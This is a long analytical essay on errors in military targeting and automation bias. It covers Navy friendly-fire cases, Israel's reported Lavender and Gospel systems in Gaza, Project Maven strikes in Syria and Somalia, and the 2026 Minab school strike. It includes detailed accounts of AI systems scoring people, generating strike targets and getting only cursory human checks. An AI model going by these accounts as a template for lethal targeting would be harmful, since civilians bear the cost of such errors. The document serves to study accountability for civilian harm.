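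Near misses leave less evidence than crashes. In February 2024 a German warship fired at an American MQ-9 drone over the Red Sea, but a technical malfunction kept the missiles from reaching it, according to Business Insider. The malfunction was in the ship's radar system, and the crew's mistake was much like the Gettysburg's. In December 2024 the Gettysburg's crew fired twice at American jets but did not fire at a third, despite having the same faulty picture. The third case may be the most instructive, because what stopped the crew could matter as much as what led them to fire earlier.

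TWZ quotes a naval officer who said that the IFF problem affected ships "across the board" and that more than 30 American warships had taken part in the recent fighting. Only the Gettysburg shot down an American jet. The fault alone therefore seldom led to a shootdown, which supports the investigators' emphasis on the crew's isolation and lack of practice. The comparison is loose, however, because few of the other ships can have faced the same mix of returning jets and incoming missiles.

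Knowing the outcome also distorts judgement. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know an event's outcome think it was more predictable than it seemed beforehand. Crist wrote, correctly, that a quick look at the console would have shown the airliner climbing. But the officer also had a gun battle, a warning about F-14s and many other readings to attend to, and it was obvious only afterwards which number mattered. If the aircraft had been an F-14 on an attack run, the same quick decision based on the same reports might have earned praise.

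Failures to fire also prompt inquiries, and their lessons can push crews towards false alarms. In May 1987 the USS Stark failed to defend itself against an Iraqi jet, whose missiles killed 37 sailors. Navy commanders then received revised rules emphasising that they did not have to wait to be shot at. Those rules were in force when the Vincennes fired, fourteen months after the attack on the Stark.

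The investigators usually belong to the organisation under investigation, and they may withhold their conclusions. The Navy redacted many of the findings about the Gettysburg. Crowe had a stake in the Vincennes inquiry because he had given the first public account of the shootdown. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares his account of an aircraft diving outside its usual air corridor with Fogarty's finding that it had been climbing inside the corridor.

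The same comparison shows why recorded data make these inquiries valuable. The ship had reported to its headquarters that the aircraft was diving, and several witnesses sincerely remembered a descent, much as pilots in the simulator experiments remembered warning signs that had never appeared. Without the tapes, the official history might still describe a diving aircraft. An inquiry with good recordings can establish that a particular failure happened, and often how, but not how common the failure is.

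The same recordings could help answer the question about frequency. Houthi forces had tried to attack American naval forces more than 200 times by the time of the Gettysburg shootdown. If the Navy kept the Aegis data from those engagements, analysts could draw a random sample of friendly and civilian aircraft that the system or an operator had marked unknown or hostile. They could then determine how often crews corrected the label, how long it took, and what information prompted the correction.

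## Reports on AI-assisted targeting in Gaza, Syria and Somalia

No outside investigator has recordings comparable to the Aegis tapes for the AI-assisted strikes of recent wars. Journalists have relied on anonymous intelligence officers, survivors and counts of the dead. Armed forces have issued denials and released a few documents. The officers can describe what accuracy tests don't measure, such as what their commanders told them to do with the software's recommendations. But each officer saw only part of an operation, and those who talk to reporters may differ from colleagues who stay silent.

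### Two target-generating programs in Gaza

In November 2023, during the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October, +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* described the Gospel, software that marks buildings from which the Israeli army believes militants operate. The Israeli magazine and its sister publication, Local Call, had interviewed seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. They said the Gospel could generate targets almost automatically, and much faster than people had before.

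The following April, +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) gave a fuller account of Lavender, the database of risk scores, drawing on six intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting. Developers gave Lavender data on known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software learned which features those people shared and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. People set a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets held about 37,000 names, most of them supposed junior members. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man entered his home, and the air force often bombed him there at night with his family.

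About two weeks into the war, according to these officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of them. The army then approved Lavender's lists for general use. Officers no longer had to look at the raw intelligence or find out why the software had chosen someone. For junior targets they checked only that the person was a man, because the two military wings have no women. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, long enough to tell a male voice from a female one, and checked dozens a day.

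### What an error rate of 10 per cent means

The 10 per cent is a share of the people Lavender marked, so the positive predictive value was 90 per cent. If that held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Among Gaza's some 2.3 million residents, a false alarm rate of only about 0.16 per cent would produce that many.

The rate probably did not hold for the whole list, because the threshold changed. B. said that on days when they ran out of targets they attacked at a lower threshold, and that Lavender then began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. If 90 per cent of the first 20,000 names were right, and a lower threshold added 17,000 names of which 70 per cent were right, the error rate for all 37,000 would be 19 per cent, though the army's check would still show 10 per cent.

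The checkers counted a target as correct if the person was affiliated with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing. A source who worked with Lavender's developers said that they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. A checker who used the same definition would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct identification. The check may also have missed errors that arose later. B. said the most common mistake occurred when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or someone else, and the army bombed whoever had the phone. Verifying that the target was male would not reveal that a son or brother had the phone.

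The 37,000 figure counts people Lavender marked, not people killed. Gaza's Government Media Office put the death toll at 14,800 by the ceasefire of late November 2023, including about 6,000 children and 4,000 women, which leaves about 4,800 men. Even if Lavender had marked all of them, they would make up only 13 per cent of the list, though the death toll omits bodies still under the rubble and the bombing continued after the ceasefire.

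Strikes on correctly identified targets also endangered civilians. Two of the officers said the army permitted strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. In 100 such strikes, a 10 per cent error rate would mean ten wrongly chosen targets, while the limit would have allowed the deaths of 1,500 to 2,000 other people. Eliminating the software's errors would have spared those ten without changing the limit. Similarly, when people decided to destroy a whole tower, the Gospel may have correctly linked an office in it to Hamas. One source who took part in earlier offensives said his unit looked for high-rises in which it could attribute half a floor to the group.

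### The Israeli military's reply

In a reply to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied the central claims. It said it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described the system the newspaper had reported on as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources on members of armed groups, and not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces could attack. It said that information systems are merely tools for analysts, and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the IDF's own further restrictions.

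In the same reply, the IDF said that it attacks only military targets, that Hamas hides its people and weapons among civilians and uses civilians as human shields, and that members of an organised armed group are lawful targets under a rule that had not changed during the war. It said that commanders weigh the expected military advantage and civilian harm of each strike individually, using what they know beforehand, and do not strike when the harm would be excessive. It added that staff review targets and choose weapons to limit harm to civilians. According to the IDF, unguided bombs are standard in developed armed forces and pilots release them at a calculated point for precision, but the clear majority of the munitions it used were guided. The IDF said it examines exceptional incidents, and it rejected outright the claim that it had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their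 homes.

| Claim | Who made it | Official reply | Other public support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software scored people by their likeness to known militants | Several officers | No AI system predicts who is a terrorist | A commander's 2023 lecture describes such a system |
| It marked about 37,000 people | Four officers | The database is not a list of people to attack | None |
| About 10 per cent were wrong | Several officers, citing an internal check | No figure given | None |
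| A check took about 20 seconds | One officer; others describe the same single check | Analysts must examine every target independently | None |

The strongest evidence against any part of the IDF's denial is the lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. +972 Magazine obtained footage of it. He described software that ranks people by their resemblance to known militants and said his team set the threshold. The army had used the software in May 2021, so it may not have been Lavender, but it did what the IDF says none of its systems do. He also stressed that people make the final decisions.

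The IDF's and the officers' accounts of the 20-second checks may not contradict each other, because the IDF described what its directives require and the officers described what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) tries to reconcile the accounts, but RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that nobody can fully judge the reports unless the IDF opens its systems to outsiders. +972 and the Guardian published the same story, but this adds less support than two independent reports would, because +972 shared its accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024). Human Rights Watch (2024) separately concluded that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

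The witnesses also disagree about timing. Some said the army approved general use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war and widened them weeks later. An officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. If E. is right, most of that bombing came before the approval, and Lavender's lists had less to do with it than the other officers suggest. The officers may have misremembered or served in different units.

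An officer who regrets his part in killing civilians might find it easier to say that a machine chose the targets or that commanders ordered him to accept them. But some admissions made the speakers look worse. One said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

### Deference or orders

The officers mostly described instructions and pressure from commanders when they talked about Lavender, although journalists and scholars often cite the system as an example of automation bias. They said commanders had set the threshold, limited the check to the target's sex, asked them to treat the software's output like an order and shouted at them for more targets. An officer who obeys such instructions may still judge the software's reliability accurately. One source said the protocol was to go ahead even when unsure about a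 particular case, because the results were statistically acceptable. Another defended the policy, saying it was not worth an intelligence officer's time to verify a junior militant and the army had to live with the errors.

If the commanders believed the 10 per cent figure and accepted it, they were choosing how many wrongful deaths to tolerate, not acting on a distorted belief. Teaching officers to question the software would not have changed that choice. The number of targets does not fully explain the pace of the checks either. At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 people takes about 206 hours, or five weeks of work for one person. Spending half an hour on each would have occupied about 115 people for a month, which a large intelligence service could probably have managed. A thorough check might take much longer, but the army could also have attacked fewer people.

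Some of the testimony suggests misplaced trust. B. said that officers checked at first that the machine wasn't confused, then came to rely on it because it was usually right. This resembles the complacency seen in laboratories, except that here the habit became the protocol. Commanders may also have shown automation bias if they applied the result of one sample to lists drawn up later with a lower threshold. B. also trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Evidence that anger makes people see more threats supports his doubt about the soldier's judgment, but it is an argument for using software alongside a calm reviewer.

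These accounts are compatible with the experiments in which Israeli personnel approved fewer strikes when the information came from software. Participants in those experiments were free to refuse. Testing whether officers in Gaza deferred to Lavender by inclination would require comparing units that had to examine the evidence with units that did not. If officers who were required to check the evidence and had time to do so still approved nearly all of the wrongly flagged names, automation bias would be the likely explanation.

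### The van at Barisha

In Syria, the software reportedly performed its part of the task correctly. On the night of 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. During the raid, aircraft attacked a van on a nearby road. Two cousins, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died, and their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat lost his right hand.

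Nobody outside the military connected the strike with AI until Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven came out in 2026. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that most American surveillance was focused on the compound when Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in the strike.

People then judged the driver's intent, and part of their reasoning is public because the broadcaster NPR sued for the Pentagon's secret 2020 review. According to NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023), troops had begun the operation by firing two volleys near the village to keep civilians indoors. At 11:26 p.m. they saw the van approach a junction where they had fought combatants moments earlier. It turned towards the compound, with American ground troops about 344 metres ahead, and drove 165 metres without anyone trying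 to stop it. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots across the road about 15 metres in front of the van, and when the van kept going, the aircraft hit it.

General McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said days later that the van had "displayed hostile intent" (NPR, 2020). The review based this judgment on the driver's failure to heed the warning. But NPR calculated that even at 15 miles per hour, the driver had two or three seconds to react on an unlit road.

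As with the car in Kabul, the van's failure to stop was evidence of a threat only to the extent that an innocent driver would have stopped. Suppose one vehicle in ten on that road was carrying attackers, who would never stop, and nine innocent drivers in ten would also fail to stop within three seconds. The van's failure to stop would then raise the chance that it was hostile from 10 per cent to 11. At the same speed, a warning given when the van turned would have left the driver about 25 seconds to stop. If only one innocent driver in five kept going after that long, failing to stop would raise the chance to 36 per cent, though troops might still have had too little evidence to fire.

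Barakat said he and his friends were farm workers driving home from an olive press. He said they had seen no warning and did not know American troops were there. The Zomia Center, a group representing him, has receipts showing that he had taken olives to a press in the preceding days. Barakat is seeking compensation, so he has a stake in this account, but military investigators never contacted him, and NPR found no sign that they visited the site.

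The official case weakened over time. A pilot had judged from secondary explosions that the van held weapons, but the review could not establish what had exploded. Officials withdrew an early claim that someone had fired from the van. An analyst recommended a top-secret annex with any intelligence showing that the men were combatants, but Central Command later found no record of one. The review still concluded that no civilians had been harmed. Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*, by a member of the monitoring group Airwars, points out that reviewers also objected to photographs that lacked metadata, the embedded record of when and where they were taken. Social media companies routinely remove this data, and the military had not asked for it in any of 93 earlier requests to Airwars. The Pentagon reopened the case in 2023 but, according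 to Shabibi, never released the result.

If the men were civilians, people acting on a correct detection misclassified them as a threat. This would be automation bias only if the commander treated the software's flag itself as a sign of danger, and no public evidence shows how he interpreted it. Maven may have contributed by drawing the van to the attention of people who were expecting an attack and had about a minute to judge it. Without the software, the van might have surprised the ground troops at closer range, and they might have shot at it anyway. NPR's account does not mention Maven, so the evidence for Maven's role comes from Manson's reporting.

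### Counting civilian deaths before and after Maven

In November 2026, Airwars and the news site The Intercept compared American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived to try to find out whether AI had made civilian deaths more or less common, which one insider's account of one strike cannot show. Manson had reported that the software reached Baledogle airbase in December 2017, after developers trained it on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia.

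According to The Intercept (2020), Airwars draws on news reports, photographs, social media, internal documents and statements by Africa Command (AFRICOM), which runs American operations in Somalia. It records a minimum number of civilian deaths for each alleged strike. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the comparison. The deaths per strike and the ratios below follow from its figures.

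| | Two years before Maven | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher average death toll per strike, which one or two very deadly strikes could explain. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but with so few strikes, a change of this size would occur by chance roughly one time in four.

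The rules for strikes had also changed in March 2017, when President Trump designated parts of Somalia an area of "active hostilities". Under President Obama, American forces could target suspected members of al-Shabab, the main insurgent group, only if they judged them a threat to the United States. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* explains that the new directive let them kill anyone they deemed a member, with less coordination between agencies. This change could have increased the number of strikes and the danger of each one without any software. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia* gives 219 strikes for Trump's first term and 51 for Biden's. Strikes fell under Biden while the military was expanding its use of Maven, so the software did not determine how often the United States struck. An investigation by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism,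 described in Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*, used Airwars data from four countries and linked civilian casualties to the rules for authorising strikes.

The comparison is weaker still because the Pentagon does not disclose which strikes used Maven. If Maven had played a part in a quarter of the later strikes and doubled the risk of civilian harm in each, from 14 to 28 per cent, the share of all strikes that harmed civilians would have risen only to 17.5 per cent. If it had instead halved the risk, the share would have fallen to about 12 per cent. With 64 strikes in one period and 153 in the other, neither effect would be distinguishable from chance.

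Counts of air strikes and civilian casualties in Somalia are uncertain. *Back Again How Airborne Strikes Against al Shabaab Further U.S. Imperialism* (2023), a legal study, found 329 likely American strikes in the Airwars data, of which AFRICOM had claimed 245. Other forces may have carried out some of the rest. An article archived by News Sniffer cites a United Nations analysis of 74 air strikes in Somalia between January 2016 and October 2017, which blamed Kenyan forces for 42 of the 57 civilian casualties. The Pentagon told Congress that its operations in Somalia had caused no civilian casualties in 2017, but Amnesty International then examined five strikes since early that year and found at least 14 civilian deaths, the Mail & Guardian reported.

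Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia. This is a fair answer to officials and companies who say AI makes targeting more precise, since they have published no figures to support the claim. But the data give equally little reason to conclude that Maven increased the harm, and The Intercept acknowledges that establishing AI's role in enough cases is "nigh impossible". A more informative comparison would start in March 2017, when American forces began about nine months of operating under the looser rules but without Maven. If strikes in those months harmed civilians as often as later ones did, the change in rules would be a more likely cause than Maven, though there may be too few strikes in that period for a firm answer.

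The American military could do much better by recording what the software contributed to each strike, which it may not always have done. In February 2024 it hit 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in one night, and an official said that Maven had helped to find targets. Press.lv's *Проект Maven* reports that the military later accepted that the strikes had probably killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim, but said it could not determine whether AI had played a part in that strike. AI's part in individual strikes is also hard to determine from accounts of the 2026 campaign against Iran.

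### A false alarm at a school

A civilian case from Baltimore County, Maryland, has a much fuller public record. On the evening of 20 October 2025, Omnilert's gun-detection software flagged a student outside Kenwood High School who was holding a crumpled bag of crisps. The school system's security staff reviewed the image, saw no weapon and cancelled the alert. The principal did not realise this and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for support. Police arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed the student and searched him before establishing that he was unarmed. Omnilert said afterwards that its process had worked as intended, because the software had raised a possible threat for people to verify. The reviewers had made the right decision, but the alert had also reached the principal, who could act on it without waiting for them. In a targeting system too, rejecting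 a false flag prevents harm only if it also stops everyone else who has seen the flag from acting on it.

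## The strike on the school in Minab, Iran

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The most detailed public account of the cause is a Bloomberg investigation from September, which the Los Angeles Times also ran as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. By its count, the strike killed more children than any other American targeting error this century.

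There is no final count of the dead. Bloomberg reports more than 150, including at least 123 children. In April the general prosecutor in Minab put the toll at 156. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, breaks this down into 120 pupils, 26 teachers, a teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Drop Site News, whose reporters interviewed teachers, parents and rescuers, also counted at least 156 dead, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168. According to NDTV's *"Will Find You"* (2026), an Iranian embassy has since claimed that all 168 were children, but this conflicts with the prosecutor's list.

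### A label that nobody corrected

The school stands on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. American intelligence had classified the site as a naval facility. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 new walls and entrances separated the school from the base. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school operated openly, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

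In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an earlier investigation, staff reviewed the building several times but never updated its entry.

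That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and in 2020 Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing problems. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data for Syria were 10 or 20 years old. The Minab entry was therefore probably not the only outdated one.

The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the walls had been up for two years and the play markings for at least one. Even images that old should have shown a school, so their age would explain less than it seems to. Unless the images were older than reported, someone must have misread them or barely looked at them.

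### Through Maven and past the reviewers

As the attack approached, Pentagon officials looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven under its old classification, along with other possible targets, and it became one of the targets recommended for the first day.

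In past conflicts, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets. With Maven, they did much of that work in several minutes. Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven*, which relays Bloomberg's findings, adds that planners had only days for work that had once taken weeks or months. In that time they reassessed and approved more than 1,000 possible targets. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war.

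People still reviewed the site at every stage. About three dozen took part before the first missile launch, including analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. The responsible commander had to decide whether there was enough intelligence and whether precautions for civilians were adequate, and answered yes to both for Minab.

If each of 36 people had an independent one-in-ten chance of noticing the school, all of them would miss it only about 2 per cent of the time. But their chances were not independent if they relied on the same database entry, and some had no reason to question it. For example, a lawyer who confirms that forces may attack a Revolutionary Guard base is right about the law, even if the building is a school.

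Two further checks might have exposed the mistake. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that reviewers would normally recheck such a target in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack. If they noticed something odd, they would ask for computer-vision software to compare old and new satellite images. The other check is target vetting, an optional test of the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. It is not publicly known whether anyone at Central Command requested either check for Minab.

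### Competing explanations

Public accounts of the strike give AI very different roles:

| Who | Main explanation | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Albergotti's sources, March | Analysts missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school | Did not cause the error and might have prevented it |
| Defense One, March | Targeting moved faster than people could validate it | Maven supplied the speed |
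| Officials in the Pentagon inquiry, September | Old intelligence, rushed planning and cuts to civilian-harm staff | Some staff relied on Maven too much |
| Palantir, September | The company is not responsible for the underlying data | No evidence that its software was at fault |

The first and third explanations are mostly compatible. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, addressed where the false label came from. The officials in the inquiry also addressed why so many people accepted it. Analysts could have caused the false label, and misplaced confidence in software could have contributed to people accepting it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was Project Maven's founding director, warned in Albergotti's article about relying too much on machine outputs. He later told Bloomberg that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

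Where the accounts conflict, the September officials had better access, because they were directly involved in an inquiry that had barely begun when Albergotti published his article on 18 March. But they may have had reasons to emphasise the software. The head of Central Command ordered the investigation into a strike his own command had carried out, and blaming AI spreads the responsibility. Palantir has an equally obvious interest in denying fault.

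Speed explains only part of the failure. American intelligence had left the wrong label in place for about nine years, under no great time pressure. The rush before the war removed a last chance to correct it, but an extra week might not have helped if reviewers had spent it rereading the same entry.

Armed forces have also made this kind of mistake without AI. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Intelligence staff had picked the wrong building, and the databases used to check the target did not show that the embassy had moved there.

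### A finished report that nobody has published

Everything known about the inquiry's findings on AI comes from unnamed officials, who told Bloomberg they could share only a limited amount. Many outlets have repeated these findings, but those relying on the same investigation add no independent support. Other parts of the story have firmer support. Anyone can buy the satellite images, and both Reuters and NPR reported that a preliminary internal review had found the United States responsible or probably responsible.

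In July, members of Congress demanded the release of findings from the investigation into the strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). CNN reported the same month that the Pentagon had delayed a related intelligence review (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). By September, officials said the main investigation had been almost complete for months.

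In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth intended to withhold the report until after the elections. The Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was continuing. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to a congressional committee within 30 days of completion, but that deadline has little effect while the Pentagon says the work is unfinished.

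The elections were held on 3 November. Later that month, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), citing The Atlantic, still listed the causes of the strike as undisclosed. There was no sign of a release by early December. In November the Army briefed bereaved families on a separate inquiry, into an Iranian drone strike that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day after the Minab strike, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*.

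### What kind of error this was

People had labelled the school a military building years earlier, and no public evidence shows that software classified it as one. Maven's accuracy at recognising tanks is therefore barely relevant to the case. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* also notes that available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided to attack the school.

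Maven did recommend the site as a target for the first day, so approving it could count as a commission error. According to earlier reports cited by The Decoder, the language model Claude suggested about 1,000 targets that day from within Maven. Albergotti described a smaller role for such models, mainly scanning and summarising documents. It is unclear from either account whether a language model had anything to do with Minab. In any case, the mistake was in the site's label. Recommending an attack on a Revolutionary Guard naval site early in the war would have been reasonable if the label had been true.

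The officials' description fits an omission error better. They said some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence about a target. Anyone who expected this could take the absence of a warning as confirmation that the entry was current.

The evidence shows only that the case resembles an omission error. The officials did not say publicly whether the people with this expectation handled the Minab file, or whether anyone skipped a check because of it. If the same staff would have approved the site without Maven, their trust in the software was mistaken but did not change the outcome.

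The case also differs from Skitka's cockpit experiment, where the aid usually worked, because Maven may have had no function for detecting stale entries. Palantir said that identifying deficiencies in intelligence was not its responsibility, and it added checks of this kind after the strike. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts said that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. Palantir staff, including former senior officers, worked at Central Command's headquarters to keep the software running, but it is unclear whether they knew about the misunderstanding.

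This kind of mistake can badly distort an estimate of risk. Suppose 20 of 1,000 targets have out-of-date entries. A planner who believes the software catches 90 per cent of them, and sees no warnings, will expect about two to remain. If the software does not check for out-of-date entries, it will give no warnings however many there are, and all 20 will remain.

In Albergotti's description of normal practice, the software would compare old and new images only if a person first noticed something odd. Some staff, however, were waiting for software to flag anything odd. Each check could therefore have depended on the other to start, which could explain how the error was missed. This is an inference from two separate accounts, and the inquiry's report may contradict it.

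Jovchevski and colleagues would probably call this weak automation bias if the reviewers had time to look, because the satellite images and business listings were readily available, although the 2019 note was not because it was in a separate system. If the pace left no time for a search, Jovchevski and colleagues would instead blame whoever set it. Either way, a general warning that AI makes mistakes would have done little to help staff who did not know which checks they had to do themselves.

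### The civilian-harm team

After the Kabul strike of 2021, the Biden administration built up specialist staff to prevent civilian deaths. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes the strategy the Pentagon launched in 2022, which called for mapping where civilians were in real time and analysing the risks to them before an attack. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025.

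Hegseth cut staff across several of these teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. Officials in the inquiry attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the team out of planning and operations. Such reviews had become routine, though they were not compulsory.

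Lawfare argues that the strike was exactly the kind of mistake these practices were meant to prevent. This is plausible, because a person mapping schools and homes around a target starts with a different question from a person checking a military database. Current and former officials told Allam that the abandoned policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the previous year. But they meant the year's operations as a whole, and Bloomberg says it is unclear whether a review would have raised questions about Minab.

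Even the full team would have struggled with the number of targets. If each review took an hour and everyone worked ten hours a day, ten people would need ten days to cover 1,000 sites, and one person would need 100 days. With only a few days available, the larger team would have had to choose which sites to examine, and a base with a long-standing classification might not have stood out. Restoring the staff would help much more if the team joined the planning early, while the list was still short.

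### The United Nations mission

In September, a fact-finding mission of the UN Human Rights Council reported reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* summarises its findings. The mission found that the school was clearly identifiable as civilian and saw no evidence of military use. It concluded that the failure to update the intelligence and verify the target went beyond negligence and was reckless, because the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building.

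Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission also found the school building was the intended point of impact. This rules out a stray missile aimed at the neighbouring base. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, describes this as a finding that the United States intentionally targeted a school building. But the crime the mission named was launching an indiscriminate attack, which is a different accusation from knowing that children were inside and choosing to kill them.

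The mission is not a court. The White House dismissed its report as the work of a council that had long talked "unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. The same report accuses Iran's government of crimes against humanity, so hostility to the United States does not easily explain the findings.

Commanders could have been reckless even if their staff sincerely expected Maven to catch old data and so underestimated the danger. An organisation can know that some of its entries are out of date without knowing which ones, and the auditors had warned about the database six years earlier. Commanders who knew of such problems and approved 1,000 targets in days had reason to expect mistakes.

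The mission says that the United States relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and failed to verify this adequately, while Bloomberg's account centres on the old classification. Both could be true, but they call for different remedies. An up-to-date map can correct a building's label, but a report that a particular person is inside needs confirmation from another source.

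### Automated re-checking

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. According to a person familiar with the work, the functions check for anything that would disqualify the target and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The same person said the functions had already caught some anomalies.

No independent evidence of the functions' effect is public. The claim comes from one unnamed person and includes no figures. Even a large number of detected anomalies would be weak evidence without the number missed and the number of false warnings.

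Some targeting experts have proposed a simpler check, in which software would compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. This would help because the information comes from outside the military's database. But public maps list some closed schools and misplace some clinics, and an enemy could list a false school to protect a base.

Such a check should still have a low decision threshold. Suppose it catches 15 of 20 out-of-date entries among 1,000 targets and wrongly flags a tenth of the other 980. Only 13 per cent of its 113 warnings would be right. But if each warning takes one analyst half an hour to resolve, six analysts could clear them all in a ten-hour day. The low threshold is justified because missing a school can kill more than 150 people, while a false alarm about a target's validity takes up some time or delays a strike.

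With software to help them, reviewers may stop checking for old entries themselves. If reviewers working alone would have found 10 of the 20 old entries, 10 wrong targets would remain. Software that caught eight of the 20 would reduce that to six if the reviewers kept checking as carefully and their misses were unrelated to the software's. If they relied on the software alone, 12 would remain, two more than without it. Some staff had already relied on a check that may not have existed before the strike, so they might well rely too heavily on a real one.

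The Pentagon could test this by adding sites converted from military to civilian use to a practice target list. It could then compare how many get past staff with the new functions and staff without them. It could also run the functions over the targets it has already struck. In April the White House claimed that all targets struck so far were legitimate military ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The school in Minab is strong evidence against that claim, and checking the rest against current images would show how many other labels were out of date.

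## Training people to judge intent and to question the machine

To protect the school in Minab, someone needed to doubt a database entry. Before the 2021 Kabul strike that killed the aid worker Zemari Ahmadi, someone needed to consider that an innocent man might also load jugs into a car. Armed forces can train people in both skills, but the skills call for different exercises, and researchers have done little to test either kind of exercise on the people who approve strikes.

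### Exercises in judging hostile intent

Before 2009, American troops bound for Afghanistan often learned about civilian casualties from a military lawyer, who briefed them on the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Some units told JCOA that these briefings did not prepare them. The military then added practical exercises, including "lanes" for escalation of force, the series of warnings soldiers should give before shooting.

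In a typical training lane, a trainee guards a mock checkpoint while a role-player drives towards it. The trainee sees the car's speed and path and perhaps the driver's hands, and can wave, shout or fire a flare before deciding whether to shoot. Instructors also gave trainees written dilemmas from real incidents and encouraged "tactical patience", or waiting for more information when waiting is safe. Rehearsals for headquarters staff also included civilian casualties.

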